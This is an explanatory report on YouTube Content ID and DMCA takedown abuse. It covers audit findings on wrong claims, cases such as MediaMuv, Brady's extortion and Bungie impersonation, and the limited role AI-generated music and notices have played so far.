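Generators sometimes seem to produce songs very close to existing ones. Zachary Bishop, an electronic musician in Iowa who performs as Zanther, sued Udio's parent company on December 4, 2026. He says in his complaint that he typed "Song in the style of Zanther" and got a track in which about 30 seconds substantially reproduced the chorus of one of his 2024 songs. Boles (2026), in *Zanther sues Udio over AI song copies and stream ripping*, calls this Bishop's strongest exhibit. No court has tested it yet. Even if he is right, a chorus can have the same tune and words as the original without its audio being similar enough for a fingerprint match.

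The best argument against the AI theory in Campbell's case is that the claimant didn't need AI. Anyone could download her videos from YouTube and submit the sound as a reference file, which would match perfectly and cost nothing. Her recordings were not in the database, so the file would not trigger an ownership conflict warning. MediaMuv did this with tens of thousands of songs.

AI would be more useful against music that is already in Content ID, where a straight copy would cause a conflict, but only if the imitation were different enough to avoid the conflict and similar enough to match the original in other people's videos. An imitation that avoids the conflict will probably be too different to match, and there is no documented case of anyone achieving both. Using an AI imitation as a reference file against the original recording therefore remains plausible but unproven, in Campbell's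 case and in general. "Murphy Rider" and possibly Vydia and YouTube know what was in those private videos, but none of them has released the audio.

### Tunes and samples that many recordings share

A recording can also lead to a claim on another musician, without either imitating the other, because both contain the same public-domain tune or the same sample. This may have happened to Campbell. YouTube shares advertising money with uploaders of some cover songs after a publisher claims the composition, and the notice about "Darling Corey" referred to sharing. If the claim was on the tune, the claimant asserted ownership of a public-domain song, and LaManna's point about exact audio matches would not apply. The notice alone isn't enough to tell which kind of claim it was.

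These disputes can become confusing. During the pandemic, the writer and musician Samantha Shokin recorded a 50-second version of the Bulgarian folk song "Bre Petrunko", which she later posted on YouTube. In 2025 or 2026 she discovered that dozens of electronic tracks contained her voice, including one with more than 4 million views. The producers had bought the recording, legitimately as far as they knew, in a sample pack called "Folk Legends" sold by Loopmasters. Loopmasters apologized, said it hadn't known, and gave her royalties on the pack.

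In October 2026, YouTube removed Shokin's own video after a takedown notice from a company called Media Nov Records. Gault (2026) reports in *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* that she sent two counter-notifications, and YouTube rejected both because it wasn't clear to YouTube whether she had a valid reason. YouTube told her to contact the claimant, which didn't answer her emails.

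Media Nov replied after a journalist contacted it. It blamed its spam folder and asked Shokin for proof that she owned the recording. Minutes later it withdrew the notice, saying the video had not "generated revenue or received views", although the video had about 125,000 views. TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026) adds that the company still claimed certain rights in the music and mentioned Philip Koutev, who popularized an arrangement of the song in 1963. The company never said which work in its catalogue had led to the complaint. YouTube restored the video about a day later.

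A likely explanation is that Media Nov's catalogue contains a track made with the sample pack and software matched Shokin's voice in it. If so, the first mistake was much like the one that affected Dan Bull, who had licensed the same beat as another rapper. Media Nov's later behavior is harder to excuse, because it asked Shokin for proof but offered none itself.

AI's role in this case is less clear than the headlines suggest. Media Nov says it runs 500 channels, and Gault's publication, 404 Media, found AI images and repetitive electronic music on the ones it examined. But Shokin herself sang on her recording, and nobody has shown that the track behind the complaint was AI-generated.

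Generators could still make such collisions more common. A Suno subscriber can produce hundreds of versions of old folk songs in a month and send them all to a distributor that registers music in Content ID. Disputes over tunes and samples shared by human recordings are well documented. It is reasonable to guess that AI music is increasing the number of disputes, but none of these cases measures an increase.

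### Who owns an AI-generated song?

In the United States, often nobody owns the copyright in AI-generated music. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that a person who only writes prompts is not the author of the output, because prompts alone give too little control over it. People can still own what they contribute. Someone who writes lyrics and asks Suno to sing them owns the lyrics, and someone who creatively edits and arranges generated passages may own the arrangement. LaManna's statement that "you cannot copyright AI" is right about a song made from a one-line prompt, but too broad for music that mixes human and machine work.

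The courts have confirmed that a copyrighted work needs a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture and named his AI system as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and he sued its director, Shira Perlmutter. A federal appeals court ruled against him in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025, and a year later the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Thaler had said that no human made the picture, so the courts didn't have to decide how much a person must contribute.

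A generator's terms of service can't give users a copyright that the law doesn't recognize. Suno lets paying subscribers use their songs commercially, but this only means that Suno won't object if they sell them.

Fully generated songs should be ineligible for Content ID, because nobody owns them and YouTube requires exclusive rights to everything in a reference file. Even a subscriber who believes the song is theirs would be making a false claim. If the song also contains part of someone else's recording, as "Run Run River" did, the original owner keeps the rights to that part.

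US copyright protects the sounds in a recording but lets other people imitate them. A new AI performance of "Four Marys" in Campbell's style might not infringe her copyright if it contained none of her audio, since the ballad is free for anyone to use. She would then have to rely on laws about names, voices and deception, which vary from place to place. AFP mentions California as a state that protects against imitation. Philip Morris of the Musicians' Union said the limits of copyright leave artists in the United Kingdom vulnerable.

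Ownership rules also do little to stop dishonest registrations, because usually nobody applies them when a file arrives. The distributor usually relies on the customer's word, as AdRev did with MediaMuv, and a fingerprint can't show whether a person made the music. Having to make another false statement wouldn't deter someone like "Murphy Rider", who was prepared to claim another singer's performances.

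Copyright ownership may never come up on streaming services, because they pay distributors for plays under a contract. A song can therefore earn royalties even if no one holds the copyright. The person who put "Water Spring Mountain" on Here We Go Magic's page could be paid without owning the song and needed only a distributor account and a band's name.

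## How often are automated claims wrong, and how many are fraudulent?

Nobody has measured how many Content ID claims are wrong or how many are fraudulent. YouTube reports that uploaders dispute about one in 200 claims. In outside tests, researchers found that Content ID claimed 45% of a set of classical recordings that YouTube's rules exempt from claims. Both figures can be right, because many people who receive a wrong claim never dispute it and few YouTube videos resemble those recordings.

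### What the dispute figures measure

In 2025 Content ID produced 2,502,941,368 claims, 14% more than the year before. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them (0.51%) and won 67.42% of those disputes, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. That is about 8.7 million wins, or one for every 290 claims.

Neither percentage measures how often claims are wrong. The 0.51% leaves out every wrong claim that nobody disputed. The 67% covers only disputed claims, which are probably more likely than the rest to be wrong.

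The outcome of a dispute doesn't show whether the claim was valid either, because the claimant decides it. YouTube counts the uploader as the winner whenever the claimant releases the claim or lets the 30 days run out. Arnórsson and colleagues cite a small study by Berkowitz of 29 disputed claims, in which claimants released eight and let the other 21 expire. A claimant with a huge catalogue may ignore a dispute over a few cents even when its claim is valid. It may also release a claim it had good reason to make, such as when the travel vlogger shows that she bought a licence.

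A software mistake, a false claim and a fraud are different things, and uploaders have different reasons to dispute them:

| What happened | Did the software find the right music? | Was the claim false? | Was it fraudulent? | Is a dispute likely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A label claims its own song in a video whose maker has a licence | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Content ID mistakes one pianist's Chopin for another's | No | Yes | No | Yes, if the pianist posted it |
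| A rapper registers a song, and Content ID matches its shared beat in another rapper's video | Yes | Yes | Not if he misunderstood his licence | Yes |
| MediaMuv claims a fan's upload of a song it stole | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A fan who posts a song without permission has little ground to dispute a claim on it, and the musician never hears about the claim. Someone who steals unregistered music can therefore collect money for years while adding little to the dispute figures.

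The total number of wrong claims depends almost entirely on how many undisputed claims were wrong. If every dispute that uploaders won in 2025 involved a wrong claim, and a share *q* of undisputed claims were also wrong, the overall error rate would be 0.35% + 99.5% × *q*. A *q* of 1% would add 25 million wrong claims, almost three times the number of disputes that uploaders won. YouTube's figures are not enough to estimate *q*, and they leave out the claims that YouTube releases when it removes a bad reference file.

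### Why so few uploaders object

YouTube says that disputes are rare but that its process "provides real recourse for uploaders" who believe they have the right to use the material. Between July and December 2023, uploaders disputed 0.42% of automatic claims and 0.97% of the claims that partners made by hand. YouTube attributes the difference to years of tuning its software. The comparison suggests that people object more when claims are worse. But partners use manual claims for music the software missed, including very brief uses, and an uploader has a better argument for using a few seconds of a song than for using all of it.

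EFF, a US digital rights organization, has a less flattering explanation. It says video makers give up the advertising money because they are afraid of the law and of losing their channels. Pixel Envy's *YouTube’s Content ID Discourages Fair Use and Controls What We See Online* quotes EFF as saying that they depend on YouTube so heavily that they "will avoid any action which would put their account in jeopardy".

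Other critics think the dispute figures already show a serious problem. In *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report: Overblocking is real* (2021), Paul Keller treated the disputes that uploaders won as proof that the software catches lawful videos. "Overblocking" is a slightly misleading word, since most claims leave the video online and take its income. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) adds that the software can't properly judge legal exceptions, such as fair use, which is a reason to expect more mistakes than people report.

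YouTube's breakdown for the second half of 2023 shows where uploaders gave up:

| Stage | Number | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,016,137,305 | Uploaders disputed 4,180,335 and took another 94,343 straight to appeal |
| Disputes | 4,180,335 | Uploaders won 2,775,188 (66%) |
| Failed disputes | 1,405,147 | Uploaders appealed 84,665 (6%) |
| Appeals from both routes | 179,008 | Uploaders won 97,175 (54%) |
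| Failed appeals | 81,833 | Uploaders canceled the appeal or deleted the video in 68,347 cases (84%) |
| Videos removed | 13,486 | Uploaders sent 2,996 counter-notifications (22%) |

When a claimant insisted on a claim, 94% of uploaders stopped contesting it. Among those who appealed and failed, 84% backed out before YouTube removed the video, which avoids a copyright strike. This fits EFF's explanation, but it would also happen if many of these uploaders had no right to the music and came to realize it. The 54% success rate on appeal suggests that some of those who stopped could have won, but people with strong cases were probably more likely to continue.

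Fear of a strike does much less to explain why a billion claims went unchallenged. A claim usually has no effect on the channel, and YouTube says claimants very rarely answer a first dispute with a takedown notice. Uploaders may not know that, but many know they used someone else's song, and many earn no advertising money that a claim could take.

Uploaders are much more willing to object when they lose the whole video. In 2025 they contested 9.9% of the removals requested through YouTube's public webform, about 19 times the rate for Content ID claims, even though a counter-notification requires giving the claimant their name and address. Part of that gap exists because the webform attracts more abuse. The rest suggests that many uploaders don't think a lost share of advertising money is worth disputing.

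Very few disagreements reach a court, so judges almost never check who was right. In 2025, 10,698 claims, or about one in 234,000, reached the last stage, at which the claimant must take legal action or see the video restored. Fewer than 1% of those, at most 106, led to a lawsuit. Claimants who don't sue may still be in the right, because a federal lawsuit costs far more than most videos earn.

### How researchers tested the software

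Dispute figures depend on people's willingness to complain. Arnórsson and colleagues avoided this problem by uploading music whose copyright status they already knew. They posted 15,740 private videos with blank screens and recorded every claim. Content ID missed about 45% of the music it should have claimed, and claimed about 45% of the music it should have left alone. Their figures come from a preliminary draft dated July 2026 and may change. *Out of Tune*, a public abstract by Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, three of the four researchers, reports the same two results.

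The researchers measured two kinds of accuracy. Matching accuracy is how often a claim names the music that is actually in the video. Enforcement accuracy is how often Content ID claims what it should and leaves the rest alone. If the software recognizes a Haydn quartet and a publisher claims the composition, the match is correct, but the claim is an enforcement error because nobody owns Haydn's music. If a new song by an independent band draws no claim, there is no match to assess, but Content ID has failed to enforce the band's rights.

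The audit didn't test fair use or private licences. The researchers asked only whether the music was open to a claim at all.

### Music that Content ID should have claimed

To test Content ID on commercial music, the researchers drew 4,000 recordings from a list of 907,473 Spotify tracks in every genre and uploaded 30-second excerpts in December 2023. Content ID claimed 2,186 of the excerpts and identified the right song in 2,141 of those claims (97.9%). The other 1,814 uploads, 45.4% of the total, received no claim.

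The software probably didn't miss many of these because it failed to recognize the sound. In a 2007 study, Google engineers tested a similar program and found that it identified between about 90% of degraded or short clips and 99.7% of full tracks. Arnórsson and colleagues used that range to adjust their result:

effective enforcement = (matching accuracy × share of uploads claimed) ÷ share the software can recognize

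With 97.9% accuracy and 54.65% of uploads claimed, between 53.7% and 59.5% of the recordings that the software could have recognized got a correct claim. At least 40% did not, most likely because nobody had registered them.

Recordings from the three major labels drew a claim about 90% of the time, compared with 51% for other labels. The gap was widest for obscure music, because Content ID usually claimed major-label recordings whether or not they were popular, while an independent recording's chances of being claimed rose steeply with its popularity.

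A missing claim isn't always a failure, because some owners don't want to make claims and others have decided that claiming isn't worth the cost. DistroKid, a large distributor, charges $4.95 a year to keep a single in Content ID and takes 20% of what it collects, so a single has to bring in about $6.20 a year before the artist makes a profit. Other musicians may never have heard of Content ID. The researchers couldn't tell why a recording drew no claim.

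Whatever the reason, these are the gaps that MediaMuv exploited, and the audit suggests that a large share of independent music is still unregistered.

The 97.9% figure also doesn't measure whether the right person was paid. The researchers compared titles and artists but not claimants, because distributors often claim songs under their own names. If MediaMuv had registered a stolen song with its real title and artist, the claim would have counted as a correct match, and also as correct enforcement, since the song was in copyright and somebody claimed it.

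### Music that nobody should have claimed

The researchers also uploaded 790 classical recordings that musicians and a museum had released for free use under Creative Commons licences. Almost half were concert recordings from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. Others were Bach performances by the pianist Kimiko Ishizaka and computer-played piano pieces by Bernd Krueger. The compositions date from 1521 to 1921 and are out of copyright. The licences make the recordings ineligible for Content ID.

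Content ID claimed 359 of the 790 (45.4%), some more than once, for a total of 417 claims. Every claim identified the wrong recording, though 92.6% identified the right composition. The researchers give the example of a 1960s performance of a Bach suite that the software identifies as a different artist's recording from 2010.

Arnórsson and colleagues blame most of Content ID's errors on the ownership data and access rules, and they consider the matching software accurate. Their results for commercial music support this. The classical results are harder to reconcile with it, because 295 of the 417 claims came from Audio ID, which is supposed to find one particular recording. If Audio ID matched an upload to a different pianist's recording of the same piece, the software made a mistake, even if the database was accurate and the claimant owned the recording it had registered.

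Someone could also have downloaded one of Ishizaka's free recordings and registered it under another pianist's name. Content ID would then match the sound perfectly, and the claim would look just like a mistaken match between two performances. The researchers couldn't rule this out because YouTube doesn't let outsiders hear reference files. The audit doesn't show how often this happens, if it happens at all.

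The remaining 122 claims came from Melody ID, which means somebody had claimed the composition. The ownership data behind these claims was often inconsistent. In 78 of the 122, the title or composer listed for the composition didn't fit the recording's title in the same entry, according to an AI model the researchers used to compare them.

The audit's 45% figure is the share of unclaimable uploads that drew a Content ID claim, not the share of all Content ID claims that are false. The share of false claims depends on how common unclaimable uploads are. If 10 of 1,000 music videos contained free classical recordings and the other 990 contained commercial music, then at the audit's rates Content ID would wrongly claim about 5 of the 10 and rightly claim about 541 of the 990. Fewer than 1% of its claims would be false. If 100 of the 1,000 videos contained free recordings, about 8% of claims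 would be false. Nobody knows the real mix, and this calculation counts only one type of false claim.

However, the relevant figure for someone who posts free classical music is 45%. Of the claims on these recordings, 96.4% were set to collect advertising money.

### Claims that apply in the wrong country

Some compositions are in copyright in Europe but not in the United States. Shostakovich's First Symphony, published in 1927, is free to use in the US, while his Fifth, from 1939, is still in copyright there. Both remain in copyright in the European Union until 2045. The researchers checked whether publishers claim such works only in countries where they are in copyright.

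The researchers needed claims on the compositions, but Content ID looks for a matching recording first. They therefore removed the high frequencies from each recording, altered its pitch and uploaded it again, up to six times, until the software stopped recognizing the performance and searched for the tune. After the last attempt, 1,368 of the 4,707 recordings still drew only recording claims, which shows how much alteration Audio ID can tolerate.

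The final sample covered 630 compositions by 22 composers. A composition could have several database entries claiming it, and the researchers examined 1,696 pairs of compositions and entries. Of the claims on compositions out of copyright in the US, 49% applied in the US, compared with 62% of the claims on compositions still in copyright there. Much of this small difference came from differences between composers, and the gap between works by the same composer was only six to nine percentage points.

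Publishers seem to choose countries for a composer's whole catalogue instead of checking each piece. This is understandable, since US copyright in an older work can depend on where it was first published and whether someone renewed the registration. The researchers used publication dates, a public music library's notes and an AI model with web search, and the three methods usually agreed. But a publisher that never checks still collects money from works it no longer owns in the US.

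### Can the pattern of claims reveal fraud?

Arnórsson and colleagues looked for signs of fraud in the 417 claims on free classical recordings. They reasoned that honest mistakes should come from many claimants, while many claims from a single claimant would suggest dishonesty or serious carelessness.

An entity called LatinAutorPerf appeared on 81 claims, or 19.4%, the most of any claimant. Universal's publishing company came next with 40, followed by the label Kontor New Media with 39. Two apparently related names, LatinAutor and UBEM, appeared only on claims that also named LatinAutorPerf. The rest came from dozens of other claimants. The major labels made relatively few claims, most of them because the software had confused a free recording with one of theirs.

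The researchers conclude that LatinAutorPerf systematically claims compositions it doesn't own or represent. They call the pattern consistent with "copyfraud", a false claim of copyright in a work that is free to use. They found online complaints about LatinAutorPerf from other video makers, and false composer data behind its claims and those of its affiliates. One entry credited a piece by Joseph Haydn, who died in 1809, to Béla Bartók, who died in 1945.

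This is good evidence that the claims were false, but weaker evidence that anyone was lying. UBEM's full name is Portuguese for the Brazilian Union of Music Publishers, and an organization that handles many publishers' catalogues could generate many false claims from one badly imported spreadsheet. The Bartók credit could be a trick to make an old piece look like it was still in copyright, but it could also come from a careless database merge, which Marshall of Thematic blamed for similar errors. Other people have also complained about LatinAutorPerf's claims, but their complaints don't show why it made those claims.

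The choice to collect money does not help to identify fraud either. Claimants chose to collect money on 96.4% of the claims on free classical music and 94.9% of the claims on commercial recordings, where somebody did own the music.

Even if all 81 claims were fraudulent, they would make up 19% of the false claims in one small classical sample, which can't be scaled up to YouTube as a whole. The sample would also miss a scheme like MediaMuv's, which targeted Latin songs that were in copyright. Researchers see only a claim's title, claimant, list of countries and instruction to run ads, which aren't enough to establish intent. Prosecutors could prove what Teran and Batista intended because they had emails, forged contracts and eventually two guilty pleas.

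YouTube has more evidence, including account histories and its correspondence with partners, but it doesn't publish an estimate of fraud in Content ID. It sorts bad requests into two categories. "Invalid" covers mistakes, such as when a news channel registered public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover and ended up claiming NASA's own video. "Abuse" covers intentional, malicious attempts to remove content through a likely false claim of ownership. YouTube publishes abuse rates only for its takedown tools. Its definition of abuse also fits Content ID fraud poorly, because people like Teran and Batista want the videos to stay up and earn money.

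Arnórsson and colleagues use a simple economic model to argue that YouTube has too little reason to find these claims. Let *r* be the advertising revenue from a view, *γ* the share an uploader gets when there is no claim, *α* the share a claimant gets, and *D* the harm to YouTube from a false claim, through disputes and damage to its reputation. Removing the claim is worth *D* − *r*(*γ* − *α*) to YouTube. If the two shares are equal, that value is just *D*. The formula leaves out the uploader's lost income, so YouTube would check less than is best for society. The model doesn't show how YouTube behaves in practice, and YouTube says it has dedicated teams that look for bad reference files.

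### Nobody has counted the claims that involve AI

YouTube's breakdown of Content ID claims separates automatic claims from manual ones and successful disputes from failed ones, but has no category for AI-generated reference files or AI-generated videos. YouTube would count Media Nov's takedown of Samantha Shokin's folk song, for example, as an ordinary removal request, and it wouldn't appear in the Content ID dispute figures.

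The audit can't show how often AI-generated music leads to wrong claims, because its commercial and free classical recordings were uploaded in late 2023, before AI-generated songs were common, and the researchers didn't check whether AI had produced any of the reference files. The results are more useful as a baseline, since Content ID was already making claims that named the wrong pianist for Bach and the wrong composer for Haydn.

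TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that Content ID claims rose from nearly 2 billion in 2023 to over 2.2 billion in 2024. Claims then rose to 2.5 billion in 2025. The dispute rate rose from 0.42% in late 2023 to 0.51% in 2025. More AI music could have contributed to both increases, but so could more uploads, larger catalogues or greater awareness of the dispute process.

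YouTube may now have the information to produce better figures. In August 2026 it added separate dispute categories for claims that a video uses an AI likeness of someone (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*). On December 4 it announced that it detects AI-simulated singing voices and excludes fully AI-generated tracks from subscription payouts (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). If YouTube can identify those tracks well enough to withhold payment, it could also count how many are in Content ID and how often uploaders dispute the resulting claims.

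## How are takedown notices abused, and what has AI changed?

People send false takedown notices to hide competitors' content and news reports, extort video makers, and settle grudges. They were doing all of this before ChatGPT came out. Some senders now use AI to invent lawyers or write notices in bulk, but YouTube's figures show no surge in abusive requests. It rejected just over 6% of requests sent through its public webform as abusive in both late 2023 and 2025.

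### What YouTube's abuse rate covers

TorrentFreak reports that in 2025 YouTube reviewers judged more than 6% of webform removal requests "a likely false assertion of copyright ownership", over ten times the rate for YouTube's other removal tools. Uploaders contested about 267,000 webform removals, or 9.9%, which implies about 2.7 million in total. On those figures, YouTube rejected abusive requests against at least 170,000 videos.

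YouTube gives a fuller breakdown for July to December 2023:

| Tool | Video removed | Invalid request | Abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public webform | 86.30% | 6.48% | 6.17% |
| Copyright Match Tool | 94.93% | 4.04% | 0.96% |
| Enterprise webform | 98.60% | 1.34% | 0.00% |

In a typical invalid request, a fan asks for a removal on a singer's behalf without permission. The abuse rate rises as access gets easier, from zero for the restricted enterprise webform to 6% for the public one.

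The 6% leaves out every forged notice that fooled YouTube, because the company counts those as ordinary removals. Counter-notifications don't show how many it missed, since YouTube forwarded only 21% of them to claimants in late 2023 and rejected 76%. Some of the rejected ones came from people who had no case and thought crediting the owner was enough. Others may have come from people with a good case who left out their address.

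The rate and the volume of requests, roughly 3 million a year, both stayed about the same while text generators became common. This is some evidence against a large increase in AI-written abuse on YouTube. But the rate would also look flat if AI helped more forged notices get past the reviewers.

### Five billion requests to Google Search

Copyright owners reported more than 5 billion web addresses to Google Search in 2025, compared with 250,000 fifteen years earlier. Most of these reports result from automation on both sides. Pirate sites keep generating new addresses, and anti-piracy firms use software to report them, sometimes before Google has found them. One firm, Link-Busters, reported 3.2 billion addresses for book publishers. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"* describes the firm's record as good because it sticks to a small group of problem sites, mostly libraries of pirated books.

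Google removed 54% of the reported addresses from its results. Another 35% weren't in its index yet, so it blocked them in advance, and 8% were repeats. It took no action on the remaining 3%. That 3% doesn't measure abuse, because it includes careless reports against Wikipedia and government websites and leaves out false notices that Google accepted.

Totals this large can also hide a serious fraud. In the case below, Google counted fraudulent notices against 117,000 addresses over several years, about 0.002% of the number reported in 2025 alone.

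### Removing a competitor's pages

In November 2023, Google sued two men in Vietnam, Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, who appeared to be connected with websites that sold printed T-shirts (Google, 2023). According to the complaint, they used at least 65 Google accounts to report other sellers' pages for copyright infringement. If Google removes a seller's page from its results, shoppers are more likely to find a competitor's.

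The senders of the notices claimed to represent Amazon, Taylor Swift and the Los Angeles Lakers. They complained in Elon Musk's name about a shirt that read "Pharmacy Technician", and sometimes entered "TESTTT" or "this is funny game" in the company name field. Although the notices were crude, Google temporarily removed many of the pages they targeted.

Between August and December 2022, notices targeted more than 35,000 of one large retailer's pages. Google says the retailer and its sellers lost over $5 million in revenue during the holiday season, and that Google itself lost $2 million to $3 million in advertising. Google also linked Nguyen to an account that posted a YouTube video explaining how to use fake complaints to reach the top of Google in three minutes.

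In *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024), a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted Google a default judgment. The two defendants never appeared in court, so nobody tested Google's allegations. The judge permanently barred the men from sending false notices or opening Google accounts, but awarded no damages. The order may also be hard to enforce against people in Vietnam who have already used dozens of false names.

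### Extorting video makers

YouTube can terminate the account of a channel that gets three copyright strikes, so people can use false takedown notices to extort channel owners. In January 2019, Christopher Brady of Omaha, Nebraska, sent false notices against two videos by each of two Minecraft YouTubers, ObbyRaidz and Kenzo. He then sent ObbyRaidz an anonymous message that said "We striked you," asked for $150 through PayPal or $75 in bitcoin, and threatened a third strike if ObbyRaidz didn't pay. He asked Kenzo for $300, or $200 in bitcoin.

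Brady had copied the videos and sent links to his copies as proof to YouTube that he had made them. YouTube (2019) admits in its complaint that it learned of the fraud only when the two victims went public. It eventually traced at least 15 online identities to him.

That summer, Brady sent four more notices against another player, Cxlvxn, with whom he seemed to be arguing online. Cxlvxn filed a counter-notification on July 4, which gave Brady his home address. On July 10, Cxlvxn announced that he had been "swatted", meaning a false emergency call had sent armed police to his home. YouTube concluded from the timing that Brady was probably responsible, but it didn't prove this.

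Brady settled with YouTube for $25,000 within about two months. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Settles Lawsuit With Alleged DMCA Extortion Scammer for $25,000* quotes his public apology, in which he admitted sending dozens of false notices. He accepted a ban on sending more. EFF (2019) noted that YouTube said it would donate the money to a nonprofit.

### Posing as the rights holder

In early 2022, the YouTuber Nicholas Minor posed as someone acting for the game developer Bungie and sent 96 takedown notices against other people's videos of its game Destiny 2, including some on Bungie's own channels. He wanted revenge rather than money. Bungie lets fans post Destiny 2 videos within certain limits, but it had sent a genuine notice against one of his videos, which had been online for eight years. Minor thought the notice was fake, and when YouTube wouldn't help, he set up the email accounts he used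 to impersonate Bungie's representative.

YouTube removed the videos, and some fans blamed Bungie. A false notice in a company's name can harm the company as well as the uploader. Minor said he had wanted to draw attention to how opaque the takedown process is. He later admitted to everything, and the judge in *Bungie Inc v. Does 1-10* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024) ruled against him without a trial.

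The court then entered a judgment of $8.1 million, a sum Minor had agreed to. TorrentFreak's *$8.1m Damages Agreed By YouTuber & Bungie For 96 Bogus DMCA Notices* reports that this was $150,000 for each of 54 copyrighted works. The law on false notices sets no fixed sum per work, so a judge might have awarded far less if Minor had fought the claim.

### Hiding news reports behind backdated copies

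A person who wants to hide an article can copy its text to another website, backdate the copy, and tell Google that the original was stolen from it. Anyone who compares the two pages will see the same words and an earlier date on the copy. After Google removes the original from its results, the person can delete the copy.

The Lumen database, run from Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center, collects takedown notices for researchers. In an early study of this trick, a Lumen researcher examined 42 notices targeting 52 web addresses and found that the trick had been spreading since 2013. Between June 2019 and January 2022, Lumen received almost 34,000 notices that looked deliberately fraudulent. Berkman Klein Center's *Takedowns* (2024) describes a campaign of tens of thousands of nearly identical notices, sent under false names from dozens of countries. Lumen can study only the notices that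 companies share with it, which include Google's but not Meta's.

Investigate Europe, a group of investigative journalists, became a target of takedown notices in 2025 after it linked the gambling company Soft2bet to more than 100 blacklisted betting sites. Peigné (2025), in *Frivolous Google copyright claims 'censor' Investigate Europe gambling exposé*, counted more than 50 notices. In 39 of them, the sender posed as Investigate Europe and accused its partners, or people who had quoted the findings, of stealing the story. Others relied on backdated copies on the blogging site Tumblr.

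The original article stayed in Google's results, but Google removed articles by partner publications in Malta, Poland, Greece and Estonia. The publications got their articles restored, and more false notices followed. Soft2bet had an obvious interest in hiding the reports, but nobody has shown that it sent the notices, and it didn't answer questions about them. Google said it uses software and people to look for abuse, including backdating.

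A false complaint can sometimes succeed without a copy of the targeted article. In June 2026 Google removed a Press Gazette article about AI-written football news after "DRF Corp" complained that the magazine had copied its work word for word. The supposed original was a Reddit post about online casinos, according to *Spurious copyright claim sees second Press Gazette story removed from Google search* (Ponsford, 2026). Google restored the article a few days later. Comparing the headlines alone would have raised doubts about the complaint.

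### Invented lawyers, articles and notices

AI-generated lawyers are the best-documented way AI has added to takedown abuse, and they appeared before ChatGPT. TechTalks' *GAN lawyers* (April 2022) exposed Arthur Davidson, a supposed Boston law firm that listed Nicole Palmer, a Columbia graduate with 30 years' experience, among its staff. Palmer didn't exist, and her portrait came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of image generator that was already good at faces.

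Two years later, a firm called Commonwealth Legal threatened a website owner with "case No. 86342". 404 Media's *A law firm of AI generated lawyers is sending fake threats* reports that a detection company said all the lawyers' faces it scanned were probably AI-generated.

The senders of these messages demanded that website owners link to other sites, because Google ranks a page higher when more sites link to it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 717* describes the messages as fraudulent DMCA takedown notices, but a real takedown notice goes to the host or search engine. Someone could also sign a real notice with an invented lawyer's name, though the name would add little, since Google accepted notices from "TESTTT".

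The use of AI to write fake source articles is still mostly a prediction. A sender could ask a chatbot to write the "original" that a newspaper supposedly copied, but a straight copy of the newspaper's article makes better evidence because it matches exactly. Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) describes an attack that used a straight copy. Someone pasted the group's article about a fake public relations firm into a fake website, then reported the group's original. AI might be more useful for filling the rest of the fake site with plausible articles, or for rewording thousands of notices so that they no longer look alike. The campaign that Lumen found in 2024 was easier to spot because its notices used only a handful of descriptions.

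Automattic, which runs the blogging service WordPress.com, accuses a monitoring company called Enforcity of sending large numbers of AI-generated notices about content that didn't exist. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) says companies that do this are "almost certainly" trying to maximize revenue. Enforcity's notices began arriving around August 2025. According to TorrentFreak, Enforcity had sent 838 by the end of the year, which was 34% of all the notices Automattic received in the second half of the year. Automattic couldn't act on any of Enforcity's notices.

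The totals are less alarming. If Enforcity's 838 notices were 34% of the total, Automattic received about 2,460 in half a year. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2023) gives 2,412 for the first half of 2023 and an average of 3,435 for the three half-years before that. Automattic rejected 86% of the notices it received in late 2025. Without Enforcity's, it would have rejected about 79%. In early 2023, before AI wrote any of the notices to WordPress.com, 77% were already incomplete.

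Enforcity's notices also took nothing down, because the pages they listed didn't exist. Staff spent time on them that could have gone to real complaints. The notices don't show that the company meant to deceive anyone, since software could have invented the web addresses without anyone checking them.

The main worry about future abuse is that automation could make it cheaper. On the freelance marketplace Fiverr, dozens of sellers offer takedown services, some for as little as €20 a request. Pedro Dias, who used to work on search quality at Google, told Waugh (2026) for *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* that businesses can use AI and automation to send 1,000 claims and be happy if 10 succeed. At €20 a request, 1,000 claims would cost €20,000, or €2,000 per success. Software could cut that to almost nothing. Dias's figures were only an example, though,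 and sending claims in bulk doesn't require AI, since an ordinary script can also fill in a form 1,000 times.

### Why false notices rarely cost the sender anything

Section 512(f) of the DMCA lets the uploader, the real copyright owner or the platform sue a person who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that something infringes copyright. It also covers lies in counter-notifications. Whoever sues must show that the platform relied on the lie and that they were harmed as a result.

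Many of these claims fail because of the word "knowingly". In *Lenz v. Universal*, Stephanie Lenz sued Universal Music over a notice against her short home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song. A federal appeals court held that copyright owners must consider fair use before they send a notice. But it also held that a sender who honestly believes a video infringes isn't liable, even if that belief is unreasonable. So the uploader has to prove what the sender believed. *Plaintiffs Make Some Progress in 512(f) Cases*, a post on the Bungie ruling, calls this requirement "typically insurmountable", though Bungie met it because Minor confessed.

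AI-written notices could make it harder to prove that a company knew a notice was false, since it can say it didn't know if nobody there read the notice before it went out. But *Lenz* also allows a court to treat deliberate blindness as knowledge, which limits that defence. In at least one earlier case, *Enttech v. Okularity*, a judge let a claim against a sender of automated notices go ahead.

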